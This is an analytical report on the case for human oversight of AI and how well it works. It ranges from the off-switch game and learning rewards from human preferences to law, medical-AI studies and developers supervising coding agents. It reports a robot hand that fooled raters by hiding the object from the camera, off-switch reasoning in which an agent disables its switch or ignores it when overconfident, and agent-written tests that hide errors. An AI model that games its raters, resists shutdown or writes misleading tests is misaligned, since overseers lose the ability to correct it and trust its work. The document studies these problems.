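Remote staff are more useful when a car can stop and wait, although a stopped car may block the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

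Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask a question once every four hours, and that a worker takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, about two workers are busy, so a team of ten can easily keep up. But if a power cut makes each car ask a question after every ten minutes of driving, the ten workers can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so they need 50 minutes to answer one from every car. A typical car then drives for ten minutes and waits for 40, which means about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stationary at any moment.

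Doubling the team to 20 would cut the wait to about 15 minutes, which would still leave 600 cars in the road. If each car instead needed confirmation only once an hour, the original ten workers could keep up, with short waits. Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It said it had introduced them out of caution when its service was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

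The remote staff, who served as a backup on ordinary days, thus became a bottleneck during the power cut. This is a form of common-cause failure, even though the workers could still see and may have answered every question correctly, because a single event made many cars need the same few people at the same time. In Fitts and colleagues' telephone example, people were supposed to cope with an overload that had stopped the machines. The reverse happened in San Francisco, where many cars waited for overloaded staff to confirm that they could cross junctions, most of which they could probably have crossed without help.

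## Arguments for human oversight of machine learning, 2012–2026

Waymo's remote workers help cars that are already on the road, but people can also influence a machine learning system while it is still learning. This gave researchers a new argument for human oversight, which means people monitoring, correcting, overriding or stopping an AI system. Three other arguments are closer to the older engineering debate: that people must be able to stop the system, that someone must have authority over its decisions and answer for them, and that people catch errors that testing missed.

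### Teaching a machine its goal

A driver gives a cruise control a target speed, but many tasks have no such number to aim for. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. To have a robot learn to scramble an egg this way, an engineer has to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward. If the formula is slightly wrong, the robot may learn to do something else that scores well.

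Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided writing the formula by learning it from people's judgments. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

- The agent, which is the program that learns the task, acts in a simulated world and adjusts its behaviour to collect more predicted reward.
- A person watches two clips of this behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
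- A second program, the reward model, adjusts its predictions of reward to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The new predictions change how the agent behaves, which produces new clips to compare.

To predict a choice, the reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals are A and B, it gives the probability that the person will prefer the first clip as

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

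Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 percent chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises a clip's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 percent. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. But people sometimes give the wrong answer even when the right one is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of those will be right by luck, so the predicted chance that a person picks the better clip never exceeds 95 percent.

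In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one that received the true reward. Results on Atari video games were mixed. In Qbert, an agent with human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

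The machine runs a fast inner loop and the person a slow outer one, as with an autopilot and a pilot. But a person who compares clips changes the controller, because each answer affects what the agent will later treat as success, whereas a pilot who sets a new heading leaves the autopilot unchanged.

Here the person guards against a mistake in the goal. As in the engineering argument, it matters that someone is present when unforeseen behaviour appears. Christiano and colleagues tested training without continued feedback by collecting all the comparisons at the start. A computer gave the answers in place of a person. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward, and there were no later ones to correct the agent's behaviour.

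The new premise is that people can recognise good behaviour even when they can neither describe nor demonstrate it. The premise is plausible for a backflip, but it depends on what the person can see. OpenAI described a related experiment in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters had the same problem as the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments indicated that a valve was closed when it was open.

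Human error can also have more lasting consequences in training. An operator who misreads a gauge spoils one operation, but raters who are consistently fooled teach the agent to repeat the mistake in every later one. Random slips do less harm because they tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, whereas more comparisons only reinforce a consistent mistake in the reward model. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar risk where developers train AI agents on their users' responses. A user who approves steps without reading them lets errors through, and may also help train the next version to treat those errors as acceptable.

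Preference learning became much more important when developers applied it to language models. In 2022, OpenAI used people's rankings of written answers to train InstructGPT, and then ChatGPT. The same year, Anthropic replaced many human comparisons with comparisons by a language model that followed a written list of principles. People supply part of the goal by writing these principles, but this makes the control loop even slower, and they see fewer of the results themselves.

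Some later methods do not use the reward model. The method in *SP3O* (2026) trains the agent directly on comparisons of clips, and also changes the assumption about what a comparison means. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people judge only what happens within a clip. But if two clips show a car covering the same distance, and one ends with the car heading for a wall, people will prefer the other because of what is about to happen. The newer method accounts for this by including the expected value of what comes next. But it assumes that people can tell from a short clip how the agent will continue, which is hard if the agent is unfamiliar.

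The people who supply the goal are in the loop during training, but they may have no part in what the system does once training ends.

### The off switch

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines under control by cutting their power at the right moments. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine would leave its off switch working. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody has programmed it to protect itself. The machine is only pursuing the goal its programmer gave it, so this problem arises even if Samuel was right to insist, in his answer to Wiener, that machines have no will.

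In the game, the machine moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, and the action may benefit or harm the person. It can switch itself off, which has zero value to the person. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The machine's only objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about the action's value.

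Suppose that a software agent is considering whether to delete a folder that looks unused. In this made-up example, deleting the folder is worth 10 units if the owner doesn't need it and costs 20 if the owner does. The agent estimates a 30 percent chance that the owner needs it. On average, deleting it without asking is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If the agent asks an owner who knows what is in the folder, the owner will allow a good deletion and stop a bad one. Asking is then worth

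0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

so the agent gains 6 units by leaving its off switch alone.

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth only

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e,

and the gain from asking falls to 6 − 13e. The table compares this agent with another that is 99 percent sure the owner doesn't need the folder. For the second agent, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.2 − 10.1e.

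| Owner's error rate (e) | Gain from asking if the agent is 70% sure | Gain from asking if the agent is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −4.9 |

The less certain agent gains by asking if the owner is wrong less than about 46 percent of the time, while the more certain agent gains only if the owner is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. Otherwise, the more certain agent calculates that it serves the owner better by ignoring the off switch.

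This is a version of the earlier break-even condition. Let p be the probability that the action is bad, L the loss if it is bad, and B the benefit if it is good. The person allows a bad action with probability r and blocks a good one with probability q. If acting without asking is better than switching off, the machine gains by asking when

q < p(1 − r)L / ((1 − p)B).

When L and B are equal, this condition is the same as the one for adding a person to an automatic system, except that the machine now makes the calculation, using its own estimate of p. If it estimates p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.3, and the owner is wrong one time in ten, the agent will calculate that asking loses 0.8 units when it would actually gain 4.7.

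Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The gain from asking is

vs − |m|c.

Here s measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the action's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the information in the person's answer. This benefit is small if the person is very erratic, because the answer then carries little information, or if the machine's uncertainty is already very low. The second term is what the machine would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike.

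They also assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the folder's owner would block 27 percent of good deletions but allow only 12 percent of bad ones, and the 70-percent-sure agent would gain 3.4 units by asking. By contrast, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving.

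Later work kept the link between deference and uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem for a machine that cannot always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough, as the last row of the table shows.

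The argument takes from engineering the premise that an informed person can catch a machine's mistake. It adds the premises that the machine aims at the person's good and that it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Christiano and colleagues' system shows how easily a design can fail to meet the last premise. It usually trained three reward models and used their disagreements to decide which clips to show people, but it averaged their predictions, and the agent optimized the average as if it were certain.

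Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. They also assumed that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about its goal. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information, and then decide for itself. The game also gives the person time to understand the proposal, though Wiener had thought people might not have enough.

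### Authority and accountability

In the off-switch game, a machine asks a person only if asking leads to better results. Some laws and policies require human involvement for other reasons.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both types to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

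The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and recommends dropping loop language because it wrongly suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. Nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it, for example. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". In this report's terms, the human is out of the loop if nobody can recall the weapon after launch, however carefully the commander decided to launch it.

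The directive also contains a safety argument. The 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* quotes its list of causes, which includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The policy also requires evidence that weapons are reliable under realistic conditions. Tests can show whether a weapon meets that requirement, but not whether a person ought to decide on the use of force. Giving a person that decision does not make the weapon safe either, since the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold its fire.

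Many campaigners and governments have asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Article 36 later explained that this requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and a system of accountability. The list resembles Billings's conditions for pilots, and does not specify how much of each is enough.

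American policy may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Five days later, a Senate committee completed a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

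Civilian law supports human oversight for a similar mixture of reasons. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. Even where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

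A bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every refusal its software recommends. European regulators say in their guidance that a "token gesture" is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

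The right applies whatever the software's error rate, even if the program makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer. An applicant who contests a refusal may supply facts missing from the record, which could well reduce errors, but nobody has to prove this to use the right.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The claim that these design requirements reduce harm is a prediction, and a provider could meet them all without the overseers ever preventing an accident.

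For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photo with the same suggested face, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Patriot batteries had this problem in 2003, when they confirmed each other's false reports.

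These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Catching what testing missed

The argument closest to the original resilience argument is that people can catch errors that developers didn't find before releasing a system. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, but this also means that developers can't list everything an agent might do. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. Testing long sequences also takes much more work than testing single answers, so some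 of the checking has to happen while the agent works.

People will not necessarily catch the errors that tests miss. A failed engine is easy to notice, but a language model's mistake may be a fluent paragraph with nothing obviously wrong. Many of the model's tasks also have no single correct answer to check against. The main new difficulty is that the person has to notice errors without an alarm and sometimes has to decide what counts as an error.

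In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a framework for organising this work, developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They treat human oversight as one safety layer among several and accept that it cannot deal with every risk. Like the engineers who studied gunners in the 1940s, they model the person as part of a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes and then watches the effect. But the system inside this loop may include other people, such as a doctor who uses an AI tool while someone else oversees the results.

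They divide oversight into at least three layers. If a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, the real-time layer is a radiologist correcting the report on a particular patient. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers track the tool's accuracy over weeks and may retrain it or withdraw it for some patients. In the compliance layer, someone makes sure the hospital meets its legal and contractual obligations.

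The separate layers matter because some failures can't be seen in a single case. If a hiring program shortlists 50 percent of men and 45 percent of equally qualified women, each decision may look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare well over a thousand decisions to distinguish the gap from chance. Even a careful, competent recruiter who reviews candidates one at a time could miss it.

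Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for an overseer to succeed. The relevant information must be available. The overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act. A suitable intervention must also be feasible at that moment. These conditions expand the earlier division of a rescue into noticing, diagnosing and acting. If each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the overseer would stop about 59 percent of failures.

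The framework provides no such probabilities. Its contributors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore help find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm, which is their own test of effective oversight. They also think real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, in which case developers would have to build in limits beforehand.

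### Should human control be permanent?

In late 2026, companies and politicians argued over how long people should keep the final say. Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its models in September. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

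The machine in the off-switch game lets people stop it because doing so raises its expected payoff, whereas Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown regardless of the expected payoff. This can be a good rule even if it sometimes leads to worse outcomes. In the folder example, an agent that is rightly 99 percent sure loses 0.8 units by deferring to an owner who is wrong one time in ten. An agent that is 99 percent sure but should be only 70 percent sure gains 4.7 units. Requiring both to defer is worthwhile if more than about 15 percent of the confident agents are overconfident in this way. The rule is therefore most useful while developers cannot tell which machines' confidence is justified.

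On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The resilience argument can't justify permanent human control, because the break-even condition becomes harder for a person to meet as machines improve. Permanent control makes more sense as a claim about who is entitled to decide.

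A few days earlier, Axios (November 2026) had reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

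Newsweek (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction roughly matches the one between authority and resilience. Whether a machine should drive depends largely on how many people it injures compared with human drivers, but a low error rate would not entitle it to govern. Many decisions fall between these cases, including some of the life-critical ones. A program that allocates donor organs completes a task but also applies a judgment about who should live, and people may reasonably want to make that judgment themselves even if the program would save more lives.

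### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, questions an assumption made by most people in this dispute, that putting a human in charge would make a real difference. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people could not do the oversight expected of them. Second, as a result, the policies legitimized faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

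In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The company kept its method secret, so neither judges nor defendants could examine how the program worked. The court accepted the scores anyway, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them.

This objection can hold even when the overseer is useful. In a hypothetical example, an agency's staff get 5 percent of cases wrong. An algorithm would get 20 percent wrong, so the agency would not adopt it without review. A reviewer who corrects half of the algorithm's errors and makes no new ones reduces its error rate to 10 percent. By the break-even condition, adding the reviewer is clearly worthwhile. But if the promise of review persuades the agency to adopt the algorithm, the agency's error rate doubles from 5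 to 10 percent.

The reviewer may then get the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber, which had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking. Overseers may also lack the time to do better. Green pointed out that they often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

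One reply is that abolishing the requirement might not stop anyone from using the algorithm. If budget cuts would have led the agency to adopt it anyway, the choice is between an error rate of 20 percent without a reviewer and 10 percent with one. Green's objection is therefore strongest where the promise of oversight determines whether an agency adopts a system, and much weaker where a system is already in use and nobody intends to withdraw it.

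Another reply, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that poor oversight results partly from poor design. They want developers to build in pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in practice. These changes would answer Green only if they worked well enough, and they would take up some of the time the automation was meant to save. Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's objection. They agree that the mere presence of an overseer may create an illusion of control, so they judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

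Green proposes relying mainly on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This deals with the problem of legitimacy, because an agency could no longer justify an algorithm just by pointing to a human reviewer. But a review before adoption cannot find failures that nobody has foreseen, so someone would still have to watch the system in use.

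The proposal also shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that its overseers can find the algorithm's mistakes. It could, for instance, plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the overseers catch with their usual workload.

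## How well people oversee machine learning systems, 2019–2026

Green proposes that agencies should have to prove their reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes. Hundreds of experiments have studied people working with AI, but few measure what an agency would need to know. Most give people a task, show them an AI system's answer and record how often the final decision is right. That score combines the mistakes people corrected with the ones they introduced, which the break-even condition separates as r and q.

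### Worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In nearly all cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

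Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across such different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 74th percentile of people working alone and the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

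People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show this pattern.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |

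The AI alone made 27 mistakes per 100 cases in both tasks. When people worked with it, the total for the birds fell to 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes. The total for the hotel reviews rose to 31, so people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

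In the experiments where the AI was better, the typical person did not meet the break-even condition, which counts against the resilience argument for ordinary mistakes.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and five of them are disasters, each as harmful as 100 ordinary mistakes. The total harm is 45 + 500 = 545 units. A reviewer who prevents three of the disasters but adds 23 ordinary mistakes raises the number of mistakes to 70 but cuts the harm to 68 + 200 = 268 units. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, this reviewer would appear to make the system worse. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, saying it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

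Most of the experiments also used cases much like those the AI had learned from, whereas the resilience argument is about surprises. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI output, describes a 2021 study that tested cases unlike the AI's training data. Even on these cases, people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. Three tasks are too few to settle the matter, but they test the resilience argument more directly than most of the other experiments do.

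### The same result with newer systems

The 2024 analysis mostly covers classification and prediction systems built before chatbots became common. *Confirmation bias* points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect better results later.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis with studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The earlier analysis had included almost none of these studies.

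| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals in the second row overlap a good deal, so the loss has not clearly grown, but it persists. People did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI working alone, and the studies they came from may not be typical.

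Vaccaro and colleagues also used AI agents for most of their analysis. The agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The researchers were therefore overseeing AI themselves, and they call their review a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

### When the AI is much better

One of the widest gaps between AI and human performance is in medical diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of test cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

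Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. The study included real emergency patients, and it extends the earlier result beyond published cases and a single company.

Physicians may be able to correct an AI system's errors even if they are less accurate than the system on average. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in 1,000 cases an AI system is wrong in 150 and physicians are right in 200. With these same scores, physicians could be right in all 150 of the cases the system got wrong, or in none of them. A physician could therefore in principle correct every error, or a physician's own diagnosis might never help.

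A physician who always trusted their own diagnosis over the system's would be right in at most 200 of the 850 cases that the system got right, and so would replace at least 650 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. A more selective reviewer who corrected only one in five of the system's mistakes would fix 30 diagnoses. This would reduce the total number of mistakes as long as the reviewer also overturned fewer than 30 of the 850 correct diagnoses, or about one in 28. That may be possible for someone who overrules the system only when a test result plainly contradicts it, because noticing that a diagnosis doesn't fit can be easier than finding the right one.

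How much people can add depends on whether they and the AI make the same mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. People and AI made systematically different errors, and groups that included both were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI. This supports the old idea that a person is a useful backup because people and computers fail differently.

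But the groups worked by combining separate diagnoses. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may adopt its mistake, so that the two diagnoses no longer differ. This could partly explain why people and AI do well when researchers combine their answers statistically, but often do badly when the person sees the AI's answer before deciding.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

People may also become worse at a task after they start using AI for it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. Colonoscopies are useful for studying this because doctors perform many of them and hospitals record the results. The doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the video.

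Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after hospitals introduced it. The sample was 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, according to *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills* (Becker's ASC). The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

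The fall in detection is large enough to matter, since any missed adenoma may later become a cancer. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may also have differed in other ways, such as why they needed the examination.

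A Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, done first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

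| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark something may search less actively on a day without it, then regain the habit within weeks. If so, the Polish study found a change in attention more than a loss of skill. That would be reassuring for training but less so for emergencies,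 when doctors have to perform well without AI from the first day.

Chance could also explain the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. The result for experienced Norwegian doctors is compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise, and the Polish result with a fall of 11 to 47 percent. A true fall of 11 to 24 percent would fit both, although the studies counted different growths. The less experienced Norwegians were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

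Neither study measured how often doctors using the AI notice what it has missed. Unaided detection is a related skill, but when the AI is running, its marks also compete for the doctor's attention.

### How developers supervise coding agents

A doctor who uses such a system still examines the patient, but a programmer who uses an AI agent may not write any of the code. Someone describes the task, the agent edits files and runs commands, and the programmer receives the finished change.

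Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise such agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They talked most about reviewing the finished code. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed its log.

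This division of labour is sensible in some ways. An agent works too fast for anyone to follow every step, and a mistake in a small, separate piece of code is easier to find and undo. Stopping an agent also loses little when people can discard its code. One developer found it better to stop an agent that had gone off course, rewrite the instructions and start again, because it could not be steered back.

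The shortcuts that developers used in review are more worrying. They often took the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to check something, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

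Each shortcut replaces a hard check with an easier one that can fail along with the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that calculates refunds, and the agent gets the rule for partial refunds wrong. If the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat the error in them, and the code will then pass every test. A developer who reads only the test results cannot detect this common-cause failure. Several participants recognised the problem and said that people must check the tests carefully. One suggested that with perfect tests nobody would need to look at the code, but tests can cover only the situations that somebody has thought of.

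Some developers worked differently. One approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes but took much more care with code that other systems depended on.

Seventeen interviews can show what developers do, but not how often they do it or how many errors get through. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. Participants also mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents. An agent that works alone for hours can do much more damage before anyone reviews the result.

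*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software project records from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of code changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. However, a formal review may be only a click, and comments per line fell for both kinds of change.

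### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these habits are part of a longer decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents practise the underlying work less, get tired of approving requests and learn to rely on shortcuts. They then become less able to notice the failures they are there to catch. Bainbridge had made a similar argument about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user is often trying to finish a job while checking it.

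Evidence supports some of these claims. Experiments have shown that people accept wrong suggestions from automatic systems, and that seeing a suggestion first shifts their own judgment towards it. Developers report that they stop reading approval requests after a while. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions. They cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues too, but Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not entirely independent support.

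The claim of a lasting decline is an inference from this evidence. An essay writer who lets a model do the thinking isn't overseeing an agent, and lower brain connectivity during one task doesn't show that the person will do worse on the next. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading may still be able to find the mistake if asked to look. To show that oversight itself degrades people, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months and count the errors they miss, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that did this.

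A tired reviewer needs a break or fewer requests, while one who has lost a skill needs practice.

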